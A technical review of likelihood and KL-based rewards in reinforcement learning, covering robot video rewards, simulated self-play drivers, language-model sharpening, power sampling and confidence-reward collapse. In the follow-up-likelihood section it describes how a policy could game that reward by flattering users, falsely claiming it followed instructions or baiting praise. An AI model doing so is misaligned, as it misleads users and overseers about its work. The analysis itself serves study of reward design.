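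*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) penalises stillness more directly. Its model predicts how the scene would change over the next moment if the task were going well, and the reward compares the predicted change with the actual one in direction and size. A perfect match scores 1, and a movement of the right size in the opposite direction scores −1. By its formula, a movement in the right direction but half the expected size scores 0.35, and no movement scores about −0.3. The reward still favours moving as the demonstrators did, so a slower but successful method would score lower.

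Li and colleagues provide the most extensive recent comparison. In the two simulated benchmarks, every agent received the benchmark's own reward and the same novelty bonus, and the first column shows agents that received only these. On the real robot, each method labelled the same 150 demonstrations with rewards, and each resulting policy had 30 trials.

| Success rate | No video reward | VIPER | Diffusion Reward | DiTaR |
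|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld, 12 tasks | 56.8% | 39.9% | 13.1% | 94.3% |
| ManiSkill, 4 tasks | 74.6% | 40.9% | 30.8% | 87.5% |
| Real robot, 3 tasks | – | 16.7% | 26.7% | 83.3% |

In simulation, agents performed worse with VIPER's reward than without it. This is more serious than losing to a newer method, because it means the likelihood term was pushing the agents toward worse behaviour, at least with the weights that Li and colleagues used.

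The exact rankings are less reliable. VIPER beats Diffusion Reward in these simulations, but Huang and colleagues found the reverse, also on MetaWorld. Their agents did well at opening a door with the simulated hand, while the goal-driven paper's supplement reports a success rate of zero for Diffusion Reward on that task. Each group ran its competitors' methods itself, and small choices, such as the weight of the bonus, evidently matter a lot. DiTaR also learned mainly from large collections of real robot video, while its competitors had only expert videos of the tasks being tested, so its lead can't all come from the change in formula. In simulation, DiTaR still relies on the benchmark's reward for completing the task, and Li and colleagues leave learning from video alone to future work.

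## Simulated drivers: likelihood compared with KL divergence

VIPER rewarded its agents for novelty instead of entropy because it had no model of how probable their own videos were, so it couldn't calculate the videos' entropy. A simulated driver's entropy can be calculated if the driver chooses each movement from a short list, because the entropy at each step is then a simple sum. Researchers have therefore been able to train drivers with a likelihood reward, a KL penalty or both, and compare the results.

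Developers of self-driving cars test their software in simulated traffic. The simulated drivers should react to the test car and drive roughly as people do, without crashing for no reason.

### Learning to drive among copies of oneself

In self-play, one policy controls all the cars in a scene, so the policy learns by driving among copies of itself. At first the cars move almost at random and crash constantly. As the policy improves, the traffic around each car improves too.

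Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, trained drivers this way in scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second traffic recordings. Each recording supplied the road layout, starting positions and destinations. A driver earned 1 for reaching its destination and lost 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. In 10,000 new scenes, the drivers reached their destinations 99.8% of the time, and fewer than 0.8% of them collided or left the road. By comparison, drivers controlled by the top two imitation models in a 2024 competition collided in 5–6% of scenes and left the road in 6–12%.

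This task reward contains nothing about driving like a person. Drivers trained on it tend to rush to their destinations and swerve sharply around obstacles.

Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, added a model of human driving to self-play. Their model, p, learned from the Waymo recordings to predict each car's next movement. It chooses among 200 motion tokens, which are short movements that the researchers obtained by clustering recorded trajectories. Each token covers a fifth of a second. With s for the situation and a for the chosen token, the reward is

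r = r_task + α·log p(a | s),

and training also subtracts β·KL(π‖p). The policy uses the same 200 tokens, so the researchers can calculate the divergence exactly. The likelihood reward depends only on the token that the car chose, while the KL penalty compares the two models' probabilities for all 200.

The human model could drive the cars itself, but the self-play policy has about one-fiftieth as many parameters and simulates traffic roughly ten times faster. It also crashes less often, with a collision rate of 3.6% in the main comparison, against 6% for the best imitation model.

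### Measuring realism

Researchers usually evaluate simulated drivers with the realism score from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. The simulator starts from one second of a recording and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. For each of nine features, such as speed, distance to the nearest object and whether the car leaves the road, the scorer makes a histogram of the simulated values. It then looks up the probability of the real driver's values in that histogram. The final score is a weighted average of the nine likelihoods.

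The score measures how likely people's behaviour is under the policy, which is the reverse of a likelihood reward. A policy that always does the same thing therefore loses points whenever the real driver did something else.

Most scores fall in a narrow range, so a difference of a few hundredths can matter. Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, tested two extremes on scenes without recorded accidents. Replaying the real driving 32 times scored 0.820, and a random policy scored 0.454.

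The other common measure is trajectory error, the average distance between a simulated car and the real one at the same moments. Researchers calculate it from the closest of the 32 versions. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists an error of 7.51 metres for cars that keep a constant velocity.

### Testing the two signals separately

Chang and colleagues trained policies with different combinations of signals and scored them on held-out scenes. In the last two rows, the policy received penalties for collisions and leaving the road but no reward for reaching a goal.

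| Training signals | Realism | Trajectory error (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0.70 | 14.43 |
| Goal and likelihood reward | 0.69 | 21.05 |
| Goal and KL penalty | 0.73 | 4.08 |
| KL penalty, no goal | 0.74 | 4.73 |
| KL penalty and likelihood reward, no goal | 0.74 | 4.68 |

The likelihood reward moved the simulated drivers further from the real trajectories and did not make them more realistic. The KL penalty cut the error by more than two-thirds. Adding the likelihood reward to the KL penalty changed almost nothing.

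The drop in realism from 0.70 to 0.69 is too small to mean much, since repeated runs with the task reward alone varied by about 0.01. The increase in trajectory error is more convincing. In the main comparison, that error varied by about 2.5 metres between runs, but the likelihood reward raised it by 6.6 metres.

A test on pedestrians and cyclists gave a similar result. Removing the KL penalty from the full method lowered their realism from 0.729 to 0.607 and raised the error from 2.07 to 12.84 metres. Self-play without any human model did better, with 0.648 and 7.71 metres. The description suggests that the likelihood reward stayed in place when the KL penalty was removed. If so, using likelihood as the only human signal was again worse than using no human signal.

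Chang and colleagues also tracked the policy's entropy during training. Under the likelihood reward alone, the log-likelihood of the chosen movements rose steadily while the entropy fell. The KL penalty also raised the log-likelihood, but the policy kept more of its entropy.

The effect of the loss of variety on the realism score depended on how the cars chose their movements. The likelihood reward improved the score slightly when each car always took its most probable token (top-1 selection), but lowered it when cars sampled from their five most probable tokens (top-5 selection). The KL penalty improved the score under both methods.

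### Sixty percent straight on, forty percent turning

Suppose that 60% of drivers go straight on at a junction and 40% turn, and that the task reward is the same either way. The log-likelihood is ln 0.6 ≈ −0.51 for going straight on and ln 0.4 ≈ −0.92 for turning, so a policy trained on the likelihood reward sends everyone straight on. The KL penalty is 0.51 if everyone goes straight on and zero if 60% of drivers do.

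The formula derived earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty also covers the combined case. For a single decision with task reward r(a), it gives

π(a) ∝ p(a)^(1 + α/β)·exp(r(a)/β).

Without a KL penalty, only the training algorithm's ordinary entropy bonus, with a weight of 0.0001, opposed collapse in these experiments. Chang and colleagues tried likelihood weights of 0.001 and 0.01, which are 10 and 100 times as large, so p would be raised to the power 10 or 100. With an exponent of 10, 98% of the cars would go straight on, and with 100, practically all of them would.

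With a KL penalty weight of 0.1 (one of the values tried) and a likelihood weight of 0.01, the exponent is only about 1.1, and 61% of cars go straight on instead of 60%. This would explain why the likelihood reward made so little difference when combined with the KL penalty, provided that run used weights of roughly these sizes.

The junction also helps explain the top-1 and top-5 results. With only one guess per driver, it is best to always guess "straight on", which is right 60% of the time. Guessing in the same proportions as human drivers choose is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). But the realism score and the trajectory error both use 32 simulated versions of each scene. If 60% of the simulated cars go straight on, the chance that none of the 32 versions includes a turn is less than one in ten million. If they all go straight on, all 32 versions are wrong in the 40% of scenes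 where the human driver turned.

Chang and colleagues give a similar explanation, that human driving is too varied for likelihood alone to provide a stable or sufficiently discriminating signal.

A likelihood reward could also affect which situations the cars get into. A car would score better waiting in a queue than driving up to the junction, because its movements in a queue are easier to predict.

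### How good the human model needs to be

Chang and colleagues repeated the training with human models of three sizes, each with and without further training on its own simulated driving. The quality of these models made little difference to the trained policy's realism. The worst model had a realism score of 0.636, yet the policy trained with it reached 0.732. Changing the number of motion tokens to 100 or 400 also had little effect.

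In the formula, the factor exp(r(a)/β) lets the task reward correct the human model's mistakes, so a policy can outperform the model. Suppose the human model leaves the road at a particular bend 5% of the time, and the task reward penalises this by 0.75. With β = 0.1, the best policy leaves the road there only about three times in 100,000. With β = 1, it does so 2.4% of the time, so the correction depends heavily on a weak KL penalty.

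The realism score may also understate the effect of a poor human model. According to Cornelisse, collisions and leaving the road account for half of the score, and a policy learns to avoid both from the task penalties. Self-play with the task reward alone scored 0.70, well above the worst human model's score.

A KL penalty doesn't always help this much. Chang and colleagues also tried a simpler human model, a behavioural clone whose input covered only each car's immediate surroundings. Penalising divergence from this clone raised realism only from 0.710 to 0.716, and the trajectory error stayed above 12 metres. They had to use a KL weight of 0.01 because larger weights made training unstable, whereas the token model worked with weights of up to 1. The small gain may therefore have been due more to the low weight than to the quality of the clone.

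### Thirty minutes of human driving

In a later study, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) got much more use out of a simple clone. They trained it on 200 nine-second recordings, or 30 minutes of driving. They then trained a policy by self-play, with a KL penalty that kept it close to the clone. Self-play ran for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. The task reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, with no likelihood reward.

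The researchers tested the policy in 10,000 new scenes, where it drove one car while all the others followed their recorded paths. Because those cars can't react, some drive into the test car from behind. They therefore separately counted at-fault collisions, in which the test car was moving towards a vehicle in front of it.

The anchored policy caused a collision in 0.7% of scenes, compared with 2.1% for self-play without human data and 1.6% for an imitation model trained on the full Waymo dataset. Its collisions were also less severe. The impact changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour in 2.0% of them, compared with 23.3% for self-play without human data.

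Realism rose from 0.680 to 0.725, and using more human data did not raise it further. Much of the change was in speed. The anchored drivers took 64 steps on average to finish a scene, while the others took 38. With anchoring, the distance ahead of or behind the real car fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres, and the sideways distance fell from 2.4 to 1.3 metres. Driving too fast probably causes a large part of the trajectory error in these experiments, and the junction example doesn't include this problem.

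On its own, the clone reached its goal without a collision or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes, while the policy anchored to it did so in about 97%. Self-play without human data also achieved about 97%. The anchored policy collided less often than self-play alone, but this was offset by its leaving the road more often (1.4% of the time, compared with 0.6%). In 200 scenes chosen for heavy interaction between cars, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues found at-fault collision rates of 2.1–2.8% for their best policies, so close encounters remain difficult.

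### The two directions of KL divergence

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues used KL(p‖π), with the human model first. This is often called forward KL, and SPACeR's KL(π‖p) is called reverse KL. Both are zero when the policy matches the human model exactly, but they penalise different mistakes.

Reverse KL averages over the policy's choices, so it becomes infinite if the policy does something that the human model gives zero probability. Forward KL is an average over the human model's choices and becomes infinite if the policy never does something that the human model sometimes does. If 99% of cars go straight on at the junction, the reverse KL is 0.46 nats and the forward KL is 1.18. If they all go straight on, the reverse KL rises only to 0.51, while the forward KL is infinite.

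Minimising forward KL is the objective of behavioural cloning, except that the policy learns to imitate in situations it reached itself, and the human model supplies the target probabilities. This signal does not reward the policy for the log-likelihood of its own actions.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares the best policies under the two penalties. Under reverse KL, the best policy is proportional to p(a)·exp(r(a)/β), as before. Under forward KL it is

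π(a) = β·p(a) / (λ − r(a)),

where λ is a constant, larger than any of the rewards, that makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponential has become a fraction, so the task reward corrects mistakes much less sharply. In the example of the bend, where the human model leaves the road 5% of the time, the best policy with β = 0.1 now does so 0.6% of the time, instead of three times in 100,000. This may be part of the reason why the anchored policy left the road more often than self-play without human data.

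Forward KL has a practical advantage when human data are scarce. A clone trained on 30 minutes of driving may assign almost no probability to many reasonable movements. Reverse KL contains −log p(a), which becomes very large for such movements. Chang and colleagues had this problem with their behavioural clone when the policy used ordinary driving controls, and had to set a minimum value for the clone's probabilities to keep training stable. Forward KL weights each movement by p(a), so movements with almost no probability under the clone have little effect on it.

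Neither direction of KL is clearly better. When Chang and colleagues switched their clone experiment from reverse to forward KL, their main conclusions stayed the same. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better for training a language model on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept more variety than the problems needed. GX-Chen and colleagues warn that forward KL does not always preserve variety, because the best policy can concentrate on a few outputs under either direction when the penalty is weak.

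### Valid driving that scores badly

The realism score compares each simulated scene with a single recording, so it can penalise good driving. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, the real driver turned into a parking lot while the simulated car continued straight along the road. The simulated car never touched the kerb, but its score for staying on the road was low because the real driver had crossed the road's edge.

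Errors in the recordings cause a similar problem. If sensor noise makes the real car appear to hit something, a simulated car scores better for colliding than for driving safely. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) gives an independent example, in which a recorded car appears to hit the edge of the road and a safer policy scores far below an ordinary imitation model. Such errors are common. In 5,000 randomly chosen scenes, Cornelisse found an apparent collision in 4.2% of recorded trajectories and apparent off-road driving in 16.3%.

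Cornelisse then copied the recorded driving exactly but removed all the collisions and off-road events. This driver scored only 0.72, which would have placed it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. The score also doesn't measure how often a car crashes within one version of a scene. Adding one collision to each of 32 otherwise perfect copies lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57, while adding a collision at every moment of a single copy barely changed it.

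These faults make small differences in realism hard to interpret, including some in the SPACeR experiments. Trajectory error also compares each scene with only one recording, so it can't distinguish a sensible alternative from bad driving. Both measures favour a policy that stays close to what people did, which the KL penalty also trains it to do. The lower rate of at-fault collisions in the 2026 study is a more independent sign that the penalty helps, although it comes from a policy trained with forward KL. Cornelisse suggests setting strict limits on collisions and leaving the road, and measuring human-likeness separately, only in the remaining behaviour.

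## Language tasks where likelihood has worked as a reward

On mathematics problems, favouring output that is already likely under the model has often raised accuracy, at least when something limited how far the optimisation could go. Giving the same answer every time does no harm on these problems as long as the answer is right, whereas simulated drivers become less realistic when they all take the most likely turning.

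Researchers have also rewarded the policy for making a fixed text, such as a reference answer or a user's reply, likely, instead of scoring the likelihood of the policy's own output.

### Training a model towards its own mode

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* examines whether a model can improve by training on its own scores for its responses. The score it studies is a response's log-likelihood under the base model, the model before this training. This is a likelihood reward in which the imitation model is also the starting policy. The paper calls this training "sharpening". A model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives the base model's most likely response a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, for example, it produces that response at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts.

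Sharpening adds no new information to the model. It could still help because finding a model's most likely response is very hard in the worst case, while calculating the likelihood of a given response is easy. A model might therefore give a good response a higher probability than any other and still rarely produce it.

The simplest method samples N responses to each of n prompts, keeps the likeliest response to each and fine-tunes the model on those. The paper's main guarantee for this method says that, up to a constant factor, the share of prompts on which the trained model gives the mode a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most

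log(M/ρ) / (δ·n) + C / N*.

Here M is the number of models that training could produce, ρ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and N* is N divided by log(2/δ). The guarantee assumes that one of those M models behaves exactly like picking the likeliest of N samples.

C is the coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of one divided by the mode's probability. The base model must already produce its mode reasonably often, or the samples won't include it. A few prompts whose modes are very unlikely can make C large. If the mode has probability one-half on 99 prompts and one in a million on the hundredth, C is about 10,000. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, any method that learns only by sampling and scoring responses needs a number of samples proportional to C. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can avoid this requirement in favourable cases.

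The guarantee covers producing the mode, but it is still an assumption that the mode is a good response. To test this, the researchers drew 50 responses to each prompt and kept the most likely one, using seven models and six sets of questions in mathematics, logic and science. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task. It beat greedy search for only some combinations, though on each task it did so for at least one model.

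They then fine-tuned models on the selected responses. The table gives the relative gain in accuracy over greedy search with the original model.

| Model | Task | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | Competition mathematics (MATH) | 19.2% ± 2.4 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | True-or-false logic (ProntoQA) | 12.5% ± 1.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Competition mathematics (MATH) | 8.9% ± 5.6 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | School arithmetic (GSM8k) | 1.8% ± 0.6 |

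These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers picked combinations that had looked promising and reported the best point in each training run.

Most of the benefit of sampling came from the first 10 or 20 samples, and accuracy sometimes fell after that. One cause was a weak base model, whose likelihoods were a poor guide to correctness. The other was the familiar bias towards short outputs. GPT-3.5's most likely answers to arithmetic problems left out the working it needed to solve them.

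Choosing among 50 samples also limits how often a bad mode is chosen. An output can be chosen only if it appears among the samples, so selection can make it at most 50 times as probable as it is in a single sample. An empty output with probability 0.001 would appear in fewer than 5% of such sets. Reinforcement learning has no such cap, and the Llama 2 policy trained on likelihood alone ended up looping.

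### Sampling from a power of the model

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) favoured likely responses without training. They aimed to sample from a distribution proportional to p⁴, where p is the base model's probability for a whole response. That distribution is the optimal policy for a likelihood reward with an entropy bonus of weight 0.25, so the experiment suggests what training on that reward might achieve.

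Sampling from p⁴ exactly is impractical, so they used an approximation. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts the new version with probability

min{1, [p(new)⁴ · q(old | new)] / [p(old)⁴ · q(new | old)]},

where q is the probability of proposing one version when starting from the other. After ten attempts at rewriting, the model goes on to the next block. A typical solution requires almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

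Raising the probabilities of whole solutions to a power differs from lowering the temperature at each token. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways. Opening A has probability 0.4 and leads to a single continuation. Opening B has probability 0.6, split equally between two continuations, so each complete solution has probability 0.3. Raising the token probabilities to the fourth power gives A a weight of 0.4⁴ and B a weight of 0.6⁴, so A is chosen only 16% of the time. Raising the probabilities of whole solutions to the fourth power gives B a weight of 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴ instead, so A is chosen 61% of the time. Karan and Du argue that the second method helps with reasoning, where an attractive first step can lead to many mediocre continuations.

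The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt. The last column gives results for models that the researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems.

| Model and test | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | Trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
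| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, science | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, science | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling nearly matches reinforcement learning on mathematics for the Qwen model and does better on programming. But low temperature alone accounts for 19 of the 25 points gained on mathematics. Power sampling's large lead over the trained Phi model on programming is due more to that model's weakness, because training had left it worse than its base model.

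Power sampling also kept more variety than reinforcement learning, and it solved more problems when each method had many attempts at every problem. It even raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 7.05 to 8.59 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general requests graded by another language model. For Phi-3.5-mini, though, low-temperature sampling did slightly better than power sampling.

An exponent of 4 gave the highest accuracy on mathematics, and Karan and Du note that maximising likelihood isn't necessarily best. This resembles the likelihood trap, where people's ratings rise with likelihood and then fall. The imperfect search may also have helped, because ten rewrites per block were probably too few to find the worst high-likelihood text. The fourth power should strongly favour short or looping responses, yet the average solution grew from 600 tokens to 679.

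Later results are mixed. *Power-SMC* (2026) aims at the same distribution with a method that runs 7 to 40 times faster and matches or beats the original algorithm in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tried the original algorithm on harder competition problems with Qwen3-4B-Base. The algorithm solved 13.75% of the 2025 problems, compared with 13.33% for greedy search, and 10.00% of 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, compared with 11.11%. The share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. So the loops can return when the problems are hard for a base model.

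### Scattered slips and shared misconceptions

Likelihood can favour correct answers because there are usually more ways to be wrong than right. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 without showing any working. It gives the correct answer, 408, with probability 0.40, and each of twelve wrong answers with probability 0.05. The model is wrong 60% of the time, but its most likely answer is correct. Raising the probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them to sum to 1 increases the chance of the correct answer from 40% to 99.7%.

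A misconception leads everyone who holds it to the same wrong answer. If a price of £100 rises by 20% and then falls by 20%, the new price is £96, but many people say £100. Suppose a model gives £100 with probability 0.45, £96 with probability 0.30 and five other answers with probability 0.05 each. Raising these probabilities to the fourth power and renormalising them cuts the chance of the right answer from 30% to 16%, and a policy that always gave the most likely answer would always be wrong here.

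| | Right answer at first | Fourth power | Mode only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips scatter | 40% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Misconception is common | 30% | 16% | 0% |

Both examples assume that the output is only the answer. When the model writes out its working, each answer's probability is divided among many solutions, and likelihood is measured for each solution rather than each answer. Suppose the right answer has a total probability of 0.4, divided equally among 400 solutions, while a wrong answer has a total of 0.1, divided equally among ten short ones. Each wrong solution is then ten times as probable as each right one. Raising each solution's probability to the fourth power makes the wrong answer 250 times as probable as the right one, although a vote among samples from the original distribution would easily have chosen the right answer.

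This fits another result in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, where choosing the most common answer among the samples generally gave larger gains than choosing the response with the highest total log-likelihood. Choosing by average log-likelihood per token also generally gave larger gains than using the total. Voting avoids penalising an answer because its solution can be written in many ways, but it can't correct a misconception.

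### When training on confidence goes on too long

Several groups have trained models with rewards based on the model's own confidence, including log-likelihood, low entropy and agreement among samples. They usually compute these rewards with the current policy.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse a reward where a response gets 1 if its answer matches the most common one among the samples, and 0 otherwise. With a KL penalty of weight β towards the current policy, the best possible update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). In the price example, with β = 1, three such updates would raise the probability of the wrong answer from 45% to 69%, then 86%, then 94%. Real updates achieve only part of this change, but He and colleagues prove that the policy still ends up giving only the majority answer, as long as that answer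 stays the same.

Their experiments followed this pattern. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, and at first the majority reward worked at least as well as a reward for correct answers. Then accuracy fell while the majority reward kept rising. The timing of this collapse varied with the settings, but it happened after around 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings they found.

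The form of the collapse depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short responses, while rewarding average log-likelihood per token or low entropy led to repetition. Majority voting and self-certainty, which rewards predictions for being far from uniform, deteriorated most slowly. In a more extreme case, a model that Zhao and colleagues trained to minimise entropy produced the same character for every prompt after a few updates.

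To see whether training corrected errors or only reinforced them, He and colleagues trained 25 copies of the model, each on a single problem, using average log-likelihood as the reward. The correctness of the greedy answer changed in three cases, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. In the other 22, the model became more confident in its original answer.

Training on a problem that the model kept getting wrong could still help it solve others. The researchers trained it on six such problems, one at a time, and tested it on two problems it hadn't seen. Its answers to both went from wrong to right. The training pushes the model towards likely answers in general, which helps wherever the most likely answer is correct, even if it is wrong for the training problem.

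Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, suggest that much of the early gain has little to do with reasoning. They trained three base models with self-certainty, token entropy and average log-likelihood. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, in some cases to below its starting point. For Qwen2.5-3B on 500 mathematics problems, they counted right answers separately from answers in the required format:

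| Training steps | Right answer, right format | Right answer, any format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

(The paper's text gives the last total as 235, but its breakdown implies that this is the number of wrong answers.) In the first 20 steps, the model learned to put its answer where the grader could find it, but it didn't find more right answers. In the next 20 steps, it lost 28 right answers.

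Zhang and colleagues link the decline to the loss of words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in reasoning. These words tend to appear where entropy is high, so training for confidence removes them. Instruction-tuned models gained little or nothing, probably because they were already confident and followed the format. Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialised in mathematics, kept improving throughout training, as one would expect if its most likely answers were more often right.

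### Rewarding reasoning that makes a known answer likely

If a reference answer exists, the reward can be the likelihood of that answer. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* has the policy write its reasoning z in response to a prompt c, then calculates

r(z) = log π(a* | c, z),

where a* is the reference answer and π is the policy itself. Training does two things at once. It reinforces reasoning that makes the answer more likely, and it trains the policy directly to give that answer after such reasoning.

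The scored text is fixed, so the policy can't raise this reward by making it shorter, blander or more repetitive. The trainer also compares several attempts at the same prompt, so the answer's length and rare words affect every attempt alike.

The reward also treats uncertainty differently. Its average is highest when the policy's probabilities match the true ones, so, like ordinary imitation, it doesn't push the policy to put all its probability on the most likely answer. Suppose that, after the policy's reasoning, one answer is right 60% of the time and another 40%. If the policy gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, its average reward is 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4, or −0.67. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the average falls to −0.98.

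Rewarding the probability π(a* | c, z) instead of its logarithm brings back the incentive to collapse. On average, it is the same as rewarding correct answers, so always giving the likelier answer gets the highest reward, as with a single guess at the junction.

The researchers tested these rewards on two models with three billion parameters, using two sets of short-answer mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after training, first with greedy search and then with plain sampling.

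| Model and problems | Correctness reward, greedy | Log-likelihood reward, greedy | Correctness reward, sampled | Log-likelihood reward, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7 | 43.3 | 41.4 | 34.7 |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9 | 56.8 | 55.4 | 44.2 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6 | 32.4 | 28.5 | 18.0 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3 | 37.9 | 38.6 | 25.8 |

With greedy search, models trained with the log-likelihood reward did about as well as those trained with the correctness reward. They did much worse with sampling, as the example would suggest, because they leave some probability on other plausible answers. Spreading probability this way also improved their predictions of the reference answers. For Llama on MATH, perplexity was 2.21 with the log-likelihood reward and 13.87 with the correctness reward. The reasoning clearly mattered, since Llama solved only 14.4% of the MATH problems when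 fine-tuned to answer without it.

*GeneralThinker* (2026) uses a similar reward because a verdict of right or wrong carries little information. It keeps the policy's reasoning, replaces the final answer with the correct one and calculates how likely the correct answer is given that reasoning. Two failed attempts can then get different rewards if one came closer.

The likelihood reward showed a weakness when reference answers were long. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs* used written proofs as the reference text, and Llama's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to about nine, most of which only marked the format. Its perplexity on the proofs was 3.04, the same as after ordinary fine-tuning without reasoning, so training with the likelihood reward had become a roundabout way of imitating the proofs. Rewarding probability without the logarithm taught the model practically nothing, because a whole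 proof's probability is too close to zero for any improvement to change the reward noticeably.

The reasoning probably shrank because, before training, shorter reasoning tended to make the reference answer more likely. A KL penalty or a penalty for short reasoning prevented the shrinking, but performance suffered. The paper mentions an earlier study in which a related reward eventually beat ordinary fine-tuning on long answers, after about ten times as much training.

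The policy still controls everything before the scored text. Models readily copy from their context, as the loops showed, so listing ten candidate answers might raise the probability of each to about one in ten. If the right answer is on the list and would otherwise have had a probability of one in a million, the reward rises by 11.5 nats even though the policy hasn't identified which answer is right. A fixed reference can also give too little reward to good reasoning that leads to a different wording, such as "0.5" where the reference has "1/2".

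### Rewarding responses that make a user's thanks likely

Open-ended requests often have no reference answer, but a user's reaction can show whether a response was any good. *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024) uses a language model in place of the user and calculates how likely it is to reply with praise or complaint. For a prompt c and a response x, the reward is

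r(x) = average of log p(f⁺ | c, x) − average of log p(f⁻ | c, x),

where f⁺ stands for favourable follow-ups such as "That makes perfect sense!" and f⁻ for unfavourable ones such as "That makes no sense!" The researchers wrote ten of each for three qualities (understanding, engagingness and following instructions) and averaged the scores for the three.

On eight collections of response pairs in which one response was preferred, follow-up likelihood under Llama-3-8B-Instruct picked the preferred response 66.4% of the time on average, compared with 56.3% for the likelihood of the response itself. On one collection, response likelihood was right only 42.6% of the time, which is below chance. The same language model supplied both scores, so the gain came from changing which text it scored. Fine-tuning that model on written feedback raised the accuracy of follow-up likelihood to 71.0%. A reward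 model trained on about a million annotated pairs reached 76.3%.

Without the subtraction, accuracy fell to 54.7% with only the favourable follow-ups and 57.5% with only the unfavourable ones. This is probably because some responses make any comment on their quality unlikely. If a response ends by asking the user for more details, the user will probably answer the question instead. Suppose praise scores −20 nats and complaint −25 after one response, and −26 and −33 after a second response that ends in a question. Praise alone favours the first response, but praise minus complaint favours the second, which scores 7 nats against 5.

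The researchers also used the score to train a model to prefer the highest-scoring of its several responses to each of 100,000 prompts over the lowest-scoring. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 28.7% to 33.2%. Qwen2-7B-Instruct's fell from 29.7% to 28.8%, but rose to 34.3% when they scored responses with the fine-tuned model. Other language models judged these comparisons, so the results are only indirect evidence of what people would prefer.

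A policy can't earn this reward by looping, since a loop should make "That makes no sense!" a more likely reply. It could still learn to flatter the user, to claim that it had followed instructions when it hadn't, or to end every response with "Does that make perfect sense?" to make the matching praise more likely. The experiment gave the model little opportunity to exploit the reward, which was only used to choose among responses the model had already written. Longer training by reinforcement learning would be a much harder test, especially as the simulated user might be easier to please than a real one.

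## Replacing likelihood with a learned judge of human origin

A likelihood reward comes from a frozen model, so an output gets the same reward however often the policy produces it. A discriminator, a classifier trained to tell human outputs from the policy's, can keep learning as the policy changes, so it can lower the reward for an answer that the policy gives much more often than people do.

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) combines a discriminator with an automatic check of correctness, in a method called Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL). The check alone misses a lot, since a corrected program can pass all its tests and still be a complete rewrite that its owner no longer recognises.

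### Training the policy and the discriminator together

Each training example pairs a prompt with a demonstration, usually a response written by a person. The policy and the discriminator start as separate copies of the same language model, and the discriminator gets an extra layer that outputs a probability. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The policy writes eight responses to each of 128 prompts.
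2. A checker passes or fails each response, for example by running a program's tests.
3. A failing response earns nothing, and a passing one earns the discriminator's estimate of the probability that it is a demonstration.
4. The policy learns to favour the responses that earned more, and the discriminator trains on equal numbers of demonstrations and passing responses from the policy.

For a response x to a prompt c, the reward is

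r(x) = pass(x) · D(φ(x), c),

where pass(x) is 1 or 0, D is the discriminator's output and φ(x) is the part or description of the response that the discriminator sees. For bug fixes, φ removes the policy's reasoning and leaves the corrected program. For stories, another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, describes the plot, characters, coherence, style and originality in up to three sentences each, and the discriminator sees only that description.

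### Why an overused output loses reward

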